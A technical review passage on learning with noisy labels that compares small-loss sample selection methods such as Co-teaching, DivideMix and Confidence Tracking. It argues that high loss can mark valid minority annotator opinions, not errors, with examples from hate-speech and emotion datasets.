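where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lowest and highest average losses among the selected examples in its class. With their setting of κ = −ln 0.7, the weights run from 1 for the lowest loss to 0.7 for the highest. *LiLAW* (2025) instead describes a method that learns its weights during training.

Arazo and colleagues keep every example, but blend its label with the model's own prediction:

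new label = (1 − w) y + w z

The new label is (1 − w)y + wz, where y is the recorded label, z is the model's prediction and w is the mixture model's estimate of the probability that the recorded label is wrong. If a cat photo is labeled "dog", the model predicts "cat" and w is 0.9, the new label is 10% "dog" and 90% "cat". An earlier version of this technique used the same w for every example, typically 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, final accuracy was 25.7% with a fixed w and 64.2% with a w that varied by example.

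Blending assumes that the model's prediction is better than the recorded label whenever the loss is high. That may be true of the cat photo, but if one annotator called a comment "hateful" and the model predicts "not hateful", the same formula gives the model's prediction more weight than the annotator's answer.

DivideMix discards the flagged labels but keeps the photos. Two networks classify slightly altered copies of each photo, and the average of their predictions becomes its new label. DivideMix then sharpens this label by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. The trusted labels also change a little, because DivideMix blends them with the model's prediction, as Arazo and colleagues do. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's split, but DivideMix makes a new split once per epoch instead of once per batch.

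Experiments by Gui and colleagues suggest that the discarded inputs can still improve training. On CIFAR-10 with 70% uniform noise, training on the selected examples alone gave a final accuracy of 82.1%. Adding the rest as unlabeled images and using the weights described above raised it to 91.3%. At 30% noise, the same change raised accuracy only from 91.1% to 93.4%.

### What newer methods changed

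Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to remove the extra computation and settings that older ones need. Training two networks, for instance, roughly doubles the computation. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that one network's selections differed more from epoch to epoch than the selections of two networks trained side by side differed from each other. Their method, *Jump-teaching*, therefore trains a single network on selections it made in an earlier epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, this worked better than having two networks select for each other. They report training up to 4.47 times as fast as previous methods, with 54% less peak memory.

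Jump-teaching also uses neither the noise rate nor a ranking within batches. It gives each class a code of +1s and −1s, chosen so that any two codes differ in half their positions, and an extra output layer predicts the code. If a cat photo is labeled "dog", the predicted code should match the code for "dog" in half the positions and differ in the other half. The loss then varies widely across positions, and the method treats that variation as a sign of a wrong label.

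Sun and colleagues replaced the two-way split with three groups. They point out that a high loss can come from a wrong label, a difficult example or an image that belongs to none of the categories. Their method first picks out trusted labels by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the model's prediction matches each label. It also trusts a label if the most similar images all share it and score well on average.

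The method divides the remaining images by giving the network two altered versions of each one and comparing its predictions. If the predictions are similar, the method treats the true class as one of the categories and uses the network's top few predictions as candidates. If they differ a lot, it treats the image as belonging to none of the categories and trains the network only on which class the image is unlikely to be.

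The cutoff for trusted labels is a running average of the scores in each class. It adapts to the data without requiring a noise rate, but some scores usually fall below the average, even in a class with no errors. The third group is for images outside the categories, not for items with several acceptable labels.

Other methods use the model's top prediction instead of its loss. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, a 2025 paper, counts how often that prediction differs from the recorded label during training. The count selected correct labels better than the loss, which worked well only in the early epochs.

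Li and Wang keep a label only if it matches the model's current top prediction, so they need no noise rate either. They present this as more reliable than the loss for classifiers trained on fixed features, but in their own comparison, a smaller share of the labels it chose were correct under both kinds of noise, though that share varied less between the two. With 40% random errors and the same number of labels kept, 82.2% of the labels chosen by agreement were correct, against 95.2% of those chosen by loss. When the errors were between similar classes, the figures were 79.2% and 82.2%.

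Another change is to score labels that the network has not trained on and so cannot have memorized. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) train a network on one set of videos and save a copy after each epoch. They then average the copies' losses on each frame of other videos. In surgery videos, this separated deliberately mislabeled segments from correct ones with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.785 for segments with their order swapped. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, scoring unseen examples gave no consistent advantage, so the extra training it can require may not always be worthwhile.

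Alwis and colleagues also caution that a high loss does not always mean a wrong label, because ambiguous frames, rare stages of an operation and unusual but genuine procedures can all produce high losses. Their method therefore ranks labels for a person to review and leaves each decision to that person.

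## Correct labels with high loss and wrong labels with low loss

Even when every example has one right answer, the small-loss rule can discard correct labels because their loss is high and keep wrong labels because their loss is low. Discarding correct labels lowers recall, the share of all correct labels that a method keeps. Keeping wrong labels lowers precision, the share of the kept labels that are correct. A stricter cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall.

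Small-loss selection can have high precision but much lower recall. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* tested a Gaussian mixture on CIFAR-100 after changing 40% of the labels to similar classes. Of the labels the mixture kept, 98.6% were correct (precision), but it kept only 63.8% of all the correct labels (recall).

### Hard examples and rare groups

Some correct labels have a high loss because the image is hard to recognize. In a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by crowdworkers, where about 40% of the labels were wrong, some dogs labeled "dog" had average losses over the first 30 epochs that overlapped with those of cats labeled "dog", so no cutoff could separate the two groups.

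Discarding hard images also makes the training data less varied. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* compared random samples of the images that the mixture model kept with images that it rejected but a second test recovered. The recovered apples appeared in more settings and from more angles, the rockets were at different stages of launch, and the clocks had different designs.

Other correctly labeled examples have a high loss because the network has trained on few similar ones. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that a large loss may mean the label is wrong, or that the example belongs to an underrepresented group that the method has not yet selected. In the second case, the network does not train on the example, so its loss stays high and the method rejects it again.

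Their remedy is to treat the loss as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which is wider for examples the method has seldom selected. They then rank examples by the lower end of that range. In simplified form, one version of the score is

score = average loss − C √(ln(4t) / n)

where t is the number of recorded losses, n is the number of times the method has selected the example, and C is a small number tuned on validation data. The average leaves out outlying losses. Suppose t is 10 and C is 0.3. An example with an average loss of 1.2 that the method has selected once scores 0.62. Another with an average loss of 0.9 and nine selections scores 0.71. The method picks the first one, despite its higher loss.

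Training on a rarely selected example helps test its label, because the loss should fall faster if the label is correct than if it is wrong. However, methods also seldom select examples with wrong labels, so a bonus for rarely selected examples favors them too. Xia and colleagues therefore keep the bonus small.

They tested this on MNIST after removing 99% of the images of the digits 0 to 4, so that those digits made up about 1% of the training set, and making 10% of the labels wrong. Labels from the rare classes made up 0.09% of Co-teaching's selections and 0.60% of theirs, and their test accuracy was nearly 30% higher than that of the methods they compared it with. With 40% noise, the shares were 0.12% for Co-teaching and 0.38% for their method. The bonus increased the share of rare digits selected at both noise levels, but it stayed below their share of the training set.

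It seems to matter much less when classes are the same size. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* reports an average accuracy of 75.8% for the method by Xia and colleagues and 76.0% for Co-teaching across eight noise settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Small classes in medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, ran ten methods on seven medical datasets. One of these, DermaMNIST, has about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes of very different sizes. They made about 20% of the training labels wrong, using a separate network to choose plausible wrong labels for each image. Co-teaching then treated the classes very differently:

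| Class | Correct labels that Co-teaching kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the largest) | Almost all | Similar to ordinary training |
| 3 and 6 | None, from early in training | Zero |
| The other four | Most, along with many wrong labels | Reduced |

In class 5, correct labels tended to have much lower losses than wrong ones. In classes 3 and 6, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset, so a cutoff high enough to keep those correct labels would also have admitted most of the wrong ones.

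Overall, ordinary training reached 80.0% accuracy, Co-teaching 73.1% and DivideMix 66.7%. With 50% noise the order reversed, to 55.4%, 65.7% and 66.9%. These overall figures are misleading, because even at 50% noise Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training in most classes other than the largest.

Ma and colleagues also changed the class sizes in a dataset of tissue images, to test whether Co-teaching does worse on small classes only because their images are harder. When the classes were nearly equal in size and 20% of the labels were wrong, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. They then removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but it did worse on the small classes, so class size alone can cause the failure.

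The problem also appears with labels from real annotators. In a set of retinal photographs, community health workers supplied the training labels, and the correct labels came from expert consensus. Co-teaching reached 38.3% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. It roughly matched ordinary training on the first three of five grades of diabetic eye disease and failed completely on the last two.

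### Wrong labels that look right

A photo of an airplane against the sea may be wrongly labeled "ship". The label fits a pattern that the network learns early, so its loss soon becomes low. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases.

Yuan and colleagues measured each example's learning time, the point at which a network first predicted its recorded label in two consecutive epochs. In this experiment, CIFAR-10 had 20,000 wrong labels, and the errors depended on the image. They sorted the mislabeled images by learning time into five groups of 4,000, added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labeled images, and trained new networks. About 12% of the labels in each training set were wrong, but the group that the first network had learned earliest reduced test accuracy the most.

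In a version with 20% noise, they also measured how the network represented the images early in training. Of the wrong labels learned early, 53.8% belonged to images closer to the center of the recorded class than to the center of their true class. The figure was 5.4% for the other wrong labels.

A further test estimated how much individual training examples raised the loss on clean validation data. The average score was 4.96 for the wrong labels that the model learned earliest and 3.01 for those it learned latest. Easy examples with correct labels scored −2.22, so they lowered the loss. A selection method can therefore keep few wrong labels but still keep the most harmful ones.

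Random errors produce fewer wrong labels with low loss than human errors do. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels. At epoch 50, the networks predicted the assigned wrong label for only 7% to 11% of the mislabeled images the researchers checked, and the original label for 71% to 79%. Tests with random noise probably make the small-loss rule look safer than it is with human errors.

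To find wrong labels that look right, Yuan and colleagues use a model from later in training, when it is starting to overfit. Such a model is usually less trustworthy, but it may by then disagree with a label it accepted early on. Their method, Early Cutting, starts with the examples learned earliest and removes those that meet three conditions under the later model:

- The loss is in the highest 10%.
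- The model's confidence in its own top prediction is in the highest 20%.
- The loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

Here is what happened when they added this step to an existing selection method, on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise:

| Type of error | Extra labels removed | Share of those that were wrong | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 56% | 89.4% → 89.7% |
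| Between similar classes | 191 | 95% | 84.3% → 84.9% |
| Pairwise | 161 | 46% | 84.7% → 85.9% |
| Dependent on the image | 300 | 91% | 83.1% → 84.3% |

Gains of about one point are large for removing so few labels, but the removal of harmful labels may not explain all of the gain. Under pairwise noise, accuracy rose by 1.2 points even though more than half of the removed labels were correct. The share of wrong labels in the selection also fell by more than those removals can account for, so the step must also have changed which other labels were selected.

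The full method repeats the selection three times. On CIFAR-100 with crowdworkers' labels, it reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the next-best method. It also trains two networks and averages their parameters over time, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the removal step.

Early Cutting may worsen the problem with rare classes, because a correctly labeled example from a rare class can also have a high loss while the model confidently predicts a common class. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method could remove such examples and bias the model against underrepresented groups.

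### Errors concentrated in a few classes

A wrong label can also get a low loss because many other examples have the same error. In *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave one CIFAR-10 class 40% wrong labels. Of the images labeled as that class, 24% came from one other class and 2% from each of the remaining eight. Some of the images in the larger group passed the small-loss filter early in training.

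Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the probability of the recorded label. For each recorded class, they average the model's predictions over all examples with that label. If photos labeled "dog" often get a high probability of "cat", many of them may be cats, so "cat" receives a large penalty weight. The score is

score = P(recorded label) − λ Σ m_j P(j)

where m_j is the penalty weight for class j, the weights for the other classes add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Higher scores are better.

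Suppose λ is 1 and the weights for photos labeled "dog" are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "horse". Take two of these photos:

| Photo | P(dog) | P(cat) | P(horse) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.085 |
| An unusual dog | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.140 |

The small-loss rule would select the cat before the dog, while the new score reverses that order. But a real dog with the same probabilities as the cat would get the same penalty, so the method keeps fewer wrong labels but risks rejecting more correct ones.

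Kong and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to a single-network version of MentorNet. With this mix of dominant and scattered errors at 40% noise, the penalty cut test error from 15.2% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100. It offers no such advantage when errors are spread evenly, because then no class dominates. At 40% random noise on CIFAR-10, test error was 14.4% with the penalty and 14.1% for Co-teaching.

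### Comparing an example with its class

Separate cutoffs for each class are a natural response to the DermaMNIST failure. *CARE* (2026) explains that models are generally less confident about rare classes, so a shared cutoff rejects too many correct labels in those classes and keeps wrong labels in common classes when the model is confident in them. Giving rare classes more weight does not fully solve the problem, because their labels are often wrong at a higher rate and the extra weight amplifies those errors.

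Ma and colleagues combined cutoffs that depend on class size with softened labels during the warm-up and a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. They added these changes to DISC, which gives each example its own cutoff and relabels some of the rest. DISC's accuracy on the retinal photographs rose from 45.2% to 57.2%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. DivideMix also improved but remained behind ordinary training on two of the three datasets with real annotation errors. Because Ma and colleagues made all three changes together, the results do not show how much the cutoffs contributed.

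Comparisons within a class also need some reliable labels in that class. If all of them are unreliable, the comparison will still rate some examples as good, and *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) notes that adjusting weights within the class cannot remove the class's overall influence on training.

### Comparing an example with its own history

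*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* selects samples by the direction in which a model's predictions move. Early in training, the probability of the true class usually rises fastest, even if it is still low. The method therefore tracks the gap between the probability of the recorded label and that of each other class.

Consider two photos labeled "dog":

| Photo | Early: P(dog), P(cat) | Later: P(dog), P(cat) | Change in gap |
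|---|---|---|---|
| A hard dog | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.28 | −0.25 to −0.08 |
| A cat | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.28 | 0 to −0.08 |

At the later point, both photos have a loss of 1.61, and the model favors "cat" for both. But the gap is rising for the dog photo and falling for the cat photo. The method applies the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and measures how consistently the later value is higher. The method accepts a label only if the label's gaps with all other classes show a significant upward trend.

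The method adds these labels to those another method has already selected. In the CIFAR-100 test with 40% errors between similar classes, it raised the Gaussian mixture's recall from 63.8% to 82.1%, while precision fell only from 98.6% to 96.5%. Test accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8%. With crowdworkers' labels, recall rose from 72.8% to 84.6% and precision fell from 89.5% to 87.0%.

Gains were smaller when the original method already kept most of the correct labels. Under 20% random noise, adding Confidence Tracking to DISC's selection rule raised recall only from 94.7% to 94.9%. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) still uses the combination as a baseline.

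Researchers disagree about how predictions during training differ between mislabeled examples and hard but correctly labeled ones. According to *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictions for mislabeled examples persistently disagree with the label, while predictions for hard examples are mixed. *D2ACE* (2026), which covers examples with several labels at once, assumes nearly the opposite: predictions for wrong labels flip often, while hard examples stay misclassified for long periods. A filter built on one assumption could discard examples that the other would keep. Confidence Tracking avoids part of this dispute by looking for rising confidence rather than stability, but its explanation still depends on many similar, correctly labeled examples pulling the model in the same direction, and a rare class may have too few. The main tests of Confidence Tracking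 used CIFAR data with classes of equal size, so they provide little evidence about cases like the two lost classes in DermaMNIST.

Confidence Tracking is the best-supported of these repairs for hard examples, but it only adds labels, so it cannot remove a wrong label with a low loss. Early Cutting and the class penalty target those wrong labels, at some risk to unusual correct ones. Class-specific cutoffs and the extra trials used by Xia and colleagues both help with rare classes, but neither fully solves the problem.

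All of these repairs also assume that each example has one right label. As a model learns from all four labels of the online comment, its probability for "hateful" might fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The gap for the lone "hateful" label would then shrink throughout training, and Confidence Tracking would not select it, even if the annotator really did consider the comment hateful.

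## What the loss measures when annotators hold different opinions

Suppose 70% of annotators consider an online comment "not hateful", 30% consider it "hateful", and nobody makes a mistake. A dataset that pools their individual labels contains many copies of the comment, about 30% of them labeled "hateful". A model that receives only the text must give every copy the same probabilities, so it can't fit both labels perfectly.

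### The loss of an opinion

The ideal model that Gui and colleagues analyzed outputs the probability of each recorded label, and it would do so even if an input had no single true class. With pooled opinions, that probability is simply the share of annotators who choose the label:

loss on label k = −ln (share of annotators who choose k)

For the comment, "not hateful" has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and "hateful" has a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The minority label's loss is more than three times as high, although every label is valid. The average over all the labels is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611, and no model that outputs one set of probabilities for the comment can achieve a lower average. On a comment that everyone labels the same way, the ideal model's average loss is 0.

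The loss measures how rare an opinion is. If one annotator in a hundred holds it, the loss is 4.605, even if that annotator read the comment carefully.

A real model usually has only a few labels for each comment, so it also relies on similar comments. If annotators split 70/30 on this comment but 90/10 on most comments that look like it, the loss on "hateful" will probably be between 1.204 and 2.303.

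### Two explanations for the same losses

Now suppose that the comment has one right answer, "not hateful", and that every annotator knows it but has a 30% chance of recording the wrong label. The pooled labels again split 70/30, so the ideal model outputs the same probabilities and the losses are again 0.357 and 1.204. Dropping the high-loss labels would now remove only errors, whereas before it would have removed only valid opinions, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the losses.

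*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with an urn that holds eight orange balls and two blue ones. Each annotator's label is a random draw from the urn. The 80/20 mix can represent either a range of valid judgments or noisy attempts to identify a hidden right answer. More labels give a better estimate of the mix, but they don't help to choose between the two interpretations.

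Even when every item has one right answer, researchers may not be able to tell from the recorded labels how often annotators are wrong. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example in which three recorded labels have probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. One transition matrix produces these figures if the second class is the true one with probability 0.59, and another produces them if that probability is 0.70. Researchers can't tell which is correct from a dataset with a single label per item, so they add assumptions to get a unique answer. Nguyen and colleagues count the small-loss rule among these assumptions.

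They prove that, for C classes, 2C − 1 labels per item are enough to settle the question in their model, which means three labels for two classes and 1,999 for a thousand. But the model assumes that each item has one true class. It could correctly estimate that 30% of the comment's labels are "hateful", but it would then treat those labels as errors. Other common assumptions have the same limitation. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several, including a cap on the error rate and errors that depend only on the true class.

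What would help is a reliable error rate from outside the disputed labels. Let q be the share of annotators who hold the minority opinion, and let e be the probability that any annotator records the opposite of their own view. The observed minority share is then

m = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

The first term counts people who hold the minority opinion and record it correctly. The second counts people who hold the majority opinion and slip. If e is known and below one half, the equation gives the opinion share:

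q = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here are some ways to produce the same 30% of "hateful" labels, all with a loss of 1.204:

| Error rate e | Annotators who hold the minority opinion | Minority labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 27.8% | 12% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 56% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% |

Estimating the error rate from disagreement alone requires assuming how much of the disagreement is error. *When Annotators Disagree* describes a method that estimates the error rate from agreement between annotators. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree about the comment 42% of the time. Attributing all of that disagreement to errors gives an error rate of 30%, even if no annotator made an error. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe a similar circularity in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective,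 then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement reflects opinion.

### When a high loss does suggest an error

A high loss can still be informative if errors are equally common on all items. Among the minority labels on an item, the share that are errors is

(1 − q)e / m

With an error rate of 5%, this simple model gives:

| Minority opinion share q | Observed minority share m | Loss on a minority label | Minority labels that are errors |
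|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 1.14 | 11% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.97 | 32% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.35 | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 2.69 | 72% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 3.00 | 100% |

As the minority opinion becomes rarer, mistakes by annotators who hold the majority opinion make up more of the minority labels. These mistakes are as common as sincere minority labels when q equals e. A loss of 1.14 is therefore weak evidence of an error, while a loss of 2.69 is fairly strong evidence.

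However, a filter that works well by this measure can still eliminate a rare opinion. Suppose 1,000 comments have a minority opinion share of 30%, another 1,000 have a share of 2%, and each comment receives ten labels. On average, a cutoff at a loss of 2 flags 680 labels, all on the comments with the 2% share. Of these, 490 are errors and 190 are valid opinions, which make up every correctly recorded instance of the 2% opinion.

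The same cutoff misses 510 of the 1,000 errors. Most of the missed errors are minority labels on the contested comments, where the loss is only 1.14. The other 160 come from people who hold the minority opinion but accidentally record the majority label. These labels have a loss below 0.4, so they look like the ones most likely to be correct in the data.

These figures are illustrative and assume two possible labels, an ideal model, and independent errors that are equally likely in both directions. If many annotators misread an instruction in the same way, their shared mistake could have a low loss.

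The assumption of a constant error rate also looks wrong. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how often annotators depart from their usual label, using cases where the same person labeled the same item twice. If each label departs from the usual one with probability e, the two labels will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The average estimate of e was 12.2% for toxic comments and 5.4% for adult content on webpages. In one group of contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that e was 17.6%.

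At different error rates, minority labels with nearly the same loss can have very different chances of being errors. With e at 5% and q at 10%, a minority label has a loss of 1.97 and a 32% chance of being an error. With e at 12.2% and q at 2%, the loss is 1.99 and the chance is 87%.

If contested items have a higher error rate, their minority labels can have lower loss than those on easy items and still be more likely to be wrong. When a comment's labels split 60/40 and the error rate is 17.6%, the minority labels have a loss of 0.92, and 29% of them are errors, meaning they depart from the annotator's usual view. On an easy item with a 1% error rate and a 5% minority opinion, the minority labels have a loss of 2.83, but only 16% of them are errors. A loss-based filter would remove the easy item's minority labels first, even though they are more reliable.

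### Stable views and momentary noise

In the simple model, q describes what people believe and e is how often they fail to record it. The measurement framework of Chew and colleagues likewise separates an annotator's stable view of an item from passing lapses. A second label from the same person can help tell the two apart, because a stable view should persist while a lapse probably won't.

In the example with a 5% error rate and a 2% minority opinion, one "hateful" label has a 28% chance of reflecting the annotator's own view. If the same annotator chooses "hateful" again later, the chance rises to 88%, provided the errors are independent. The ideal pooled model's loss on the label is 2.69 both times.

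Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the sentence pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose four annotators later reviewed their own explanations. They defined an error in two ways, as a label that differed from the consensus and as a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant a label that its own annotator rejected. So labels that departed from the consensus were concentrated on items where annotators were, if anything, more likely to stand by their answers. Part of the ninefold difference comes from the definitions, because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if annotators judged more than one label valid. The lower odds of self-rejection are stronger evidence, because that definition would not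 directly produce them.

The annotators also differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the items hardly differed. In a statistical model with no other predictors, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. The annotator was the best predictor of these self-declared errors, but a filter based on pooled losses can't take this into account, because the pooled model has no information about who gave each label.

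These estimates are rough because they come from only four annotators and one task. Each annotator reviewed an explanation only once, so a rejection could reflect an earlier mistake, a later lapse or a change of mind. Chew and colleagues also caution that annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or a background, which would not make their view correct.

Repeated labels in other studies suggest that momentary noise is substantial. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own earlier label 74% of the time and agreed with each other 67% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so ordinary data would probably show more consistency.

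*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a similar gap in recognizing social influence techniques. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44, and their agreement with each other was about 0.32. Some of the changes in their own labels may reflect learning.

Changes in one person's labels may also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's repeated readings of three Sumerian myths, up to ten months apart. In two of the myths, the expert used much the same sequence of labels each time but often started a label one step earlier or later. The evidence comes from only one reader, but it is a reason not to treat every inconsistency as a random slip.

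### Three ways to train, three meanings of a high loss

The meaning of a high loss also depends on which labels the model trains on. Here is what an ideal model would output for the comment with a 70/30 split:

| Training labels | Probability of "hateful" | Loss on "hateful" | What a high loss mainly marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three annotators | 0.216 | 1.53 | A contested item |
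| Pooled individual labels | 0.30 | 1.20 | A minority label |
| One annotator's labels, if that person chooses "hateful" 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | A label unusual for that annotator |

**Majority labels.** The dataset has only the majority label for each comment, so individual minority labels are lost. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the result of a vote. If 30% of annotators would label a comment "hateful" and three annotators vote, "hateful" wins with probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216. About one in five such comments therefore gets the label that most annotators would reject.

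The model can't predict from the text which comments had an unusual panel, so its loss is usually higher where the panel's vote could easily go either way. On comments with a 55/45 split, the loss is 0.55 for the more common result and 0.86 for the other. On comments with a 95/5 split, the loss is 0.007 for the more common result and 4.93 for the other, which fewer than one panel in a hundred produces.

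Under majority voting, larger panels make contested comments look more settled. Resnick and colleagues point out that a majority vote over-represents the most common label. A label that 60% of annotators choose wins in 65% of three-person panels, and that figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

When labels are pooled, every annotator's label stays in the data, and each label's loss depends on how many people agree with it. The small-loss rule filters out minority opinions most directly in this case.

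An annotator head is an output layer that predicts one person's labels, on top of a network that all the heads share. If the head fits an annotator well, agreement with the majority no longer determines the loss. For someone who would choose "hateful" 95% of the time, the label "not hateful" has a loss of 3.00, even though most other annotators would choose "not hateful". The high loss could come from a slip or from a considered exception to that person's usual pattern.

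This works only if the annotator's head has enough data. Suppose an annotator agrees with the majority on 18 of 20 comments. The shared network learns mainly from other people's labels, so its features are good at predicting the majority label. A head that uses them to do so fits 18 of the 20 labels, and two exceptions are too few for it to learn what they have in common. On a new comment, the head will therefore tend to predict the majority label, and if the annotator disagrees with the majority, their label will again have a high loss.

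A simple weighted average shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose an annotator has labeled n similar comments, all as "hateful", and the head's estimate also gives the group's 30% rate as much weight as 20 labels:

P(hateful) = (n + 20 × 0.3) / (n + 20)

With five labels, the result is 0.44 and the loss is 0.82. With 200 labels, the result is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. Real heads don't follow this formula exactly, but techniques that limit overfitting can have a similar effect.

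Gordon and colleagues found signs of the same problem with a different kind of model, which predicts each annotator's labels from patterns across annotators. On toxic comments, its predictions for unseen labels were wrong 22.2% of the time, while annotators departed from their usual view only an estimated 12.2% of the time, based on the repeated labels. They attribute the gap partly to sparse data, because many annotators had labeled very few comments. They also warn that such models predict poorly for people whose stable opinions don't match those of any group.

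### How filtering erases disagreement

Suppose ten annotators label the comment, and three of them choose "hateful". If an ideal model is trained on the pooled labels, a filter with a cutoff at a loss of 1 drops those three labels and keeps the other seven. The remaining labels are all "not hateful", so an ideal model trained on them gives that label a probability of 1. Relabeling the three as "not hateful" leads to the same probability, but the comment then seems to have ten unanimous annotators instead of seven.

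Gentler methods also reduce the minority's share. If the three labels count half as much as the others, the share falls from 30% to 1.5/8.5, or 17.6%. Blending labels with the model's predictions, as Arazo and colleagues do, can reduce it further. With a blending weight of 0.9 for the three flagged labels and 0 for the rest, each flagged label becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 "hateful"

The average over all ten labels is then 11.1%. If the next model learns this new share and the method blends the original labels again with the same weights, the share falls to 6.0%. Further rounds bring it down to about 4%.

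A fixed cutoff also draws an arbitrary line between similar comments. A loss of 1 corresponds to a share of 36.8%, so at that cutoff a comment with a 63/37 split keeps all its labels, while one with a 64/36 split has its minority labels removed and becomes unanimous.

Errors alone would not justify such a large change. Even at the 12.2% error rate that Gordon and colleagues estimated for toxic comments, the formula for q reduces an observed minority share of 30% only to 23.5%, while the filter reduces it to zero. Gordon and colleagues object to the related practice of removing disputed items because it hides beliefs that a system's users still hold.

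Filtering also removes the evidence that could reveal the mistake. Before filtering, two randomly chosen annotators agree about the comment 58% of the time. Afterward, the remaining labels all agree, so anyone who checks agreement in the filtered data could conclude that the comment had one right answer.

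## The hate-speech and emotion study that tied high loss to minority labels

The most direct evidence that high loss goes with minority labels comes from *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2024). Jinadu and Ding trained models on hate-speech and emotion labels from many annotators and concluded that "higher loss is associated with minority opinions". They also proposed a way to correct annotators' mistakes without removing their opinions. An earlier version, *Loss Modeling for Multi-Annotator Datasets*, appeared at a 2023 workshop. The association is weak, and some of their numbers are hard to reconcile with the datasets.

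### The two datasets

The hate-speech labels come from *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022), for which annotators judged whether posts from the social network Gab contained "hate-based rhetoric". The emotion labels come from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which annotators read Reddit comments and chose from 27 emotions or "neutral". Jinadu and Ding used six of these emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and treated each as a separate yes-or-no question.

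| | Gab Hate Corpus | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 27,665 posts | 58,009 comments |
| Annotators | 18 | 82 |
| Labels per item | At least 3 | 3 or 5 |
| Average labels per annotator | About 4,800 | About 2,400 |
| How common "yes" is | About 9% of posts | 1.6% to 4.0% of labels, depending on the emotion |

The label "yes" is rare in both datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,599 hateful Gab posts and 24,977 others. For the emotion data, *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports rates of 1.6% for fear and 4.0% for joy.

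Gab annotators applied a written definition of hate, and GoEmotions annotators identified the emotions the writer expressed, choosing only those they were reasonably confident about. Neither task asked annotators how they personally felt. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) classes both datasets as prescriptive, meaning that their instructions discourage subjective judgment. A minority label in these data could therefore be a misapplied rule or a misread comment, so "minority label" is a safer description than "minority opinion".

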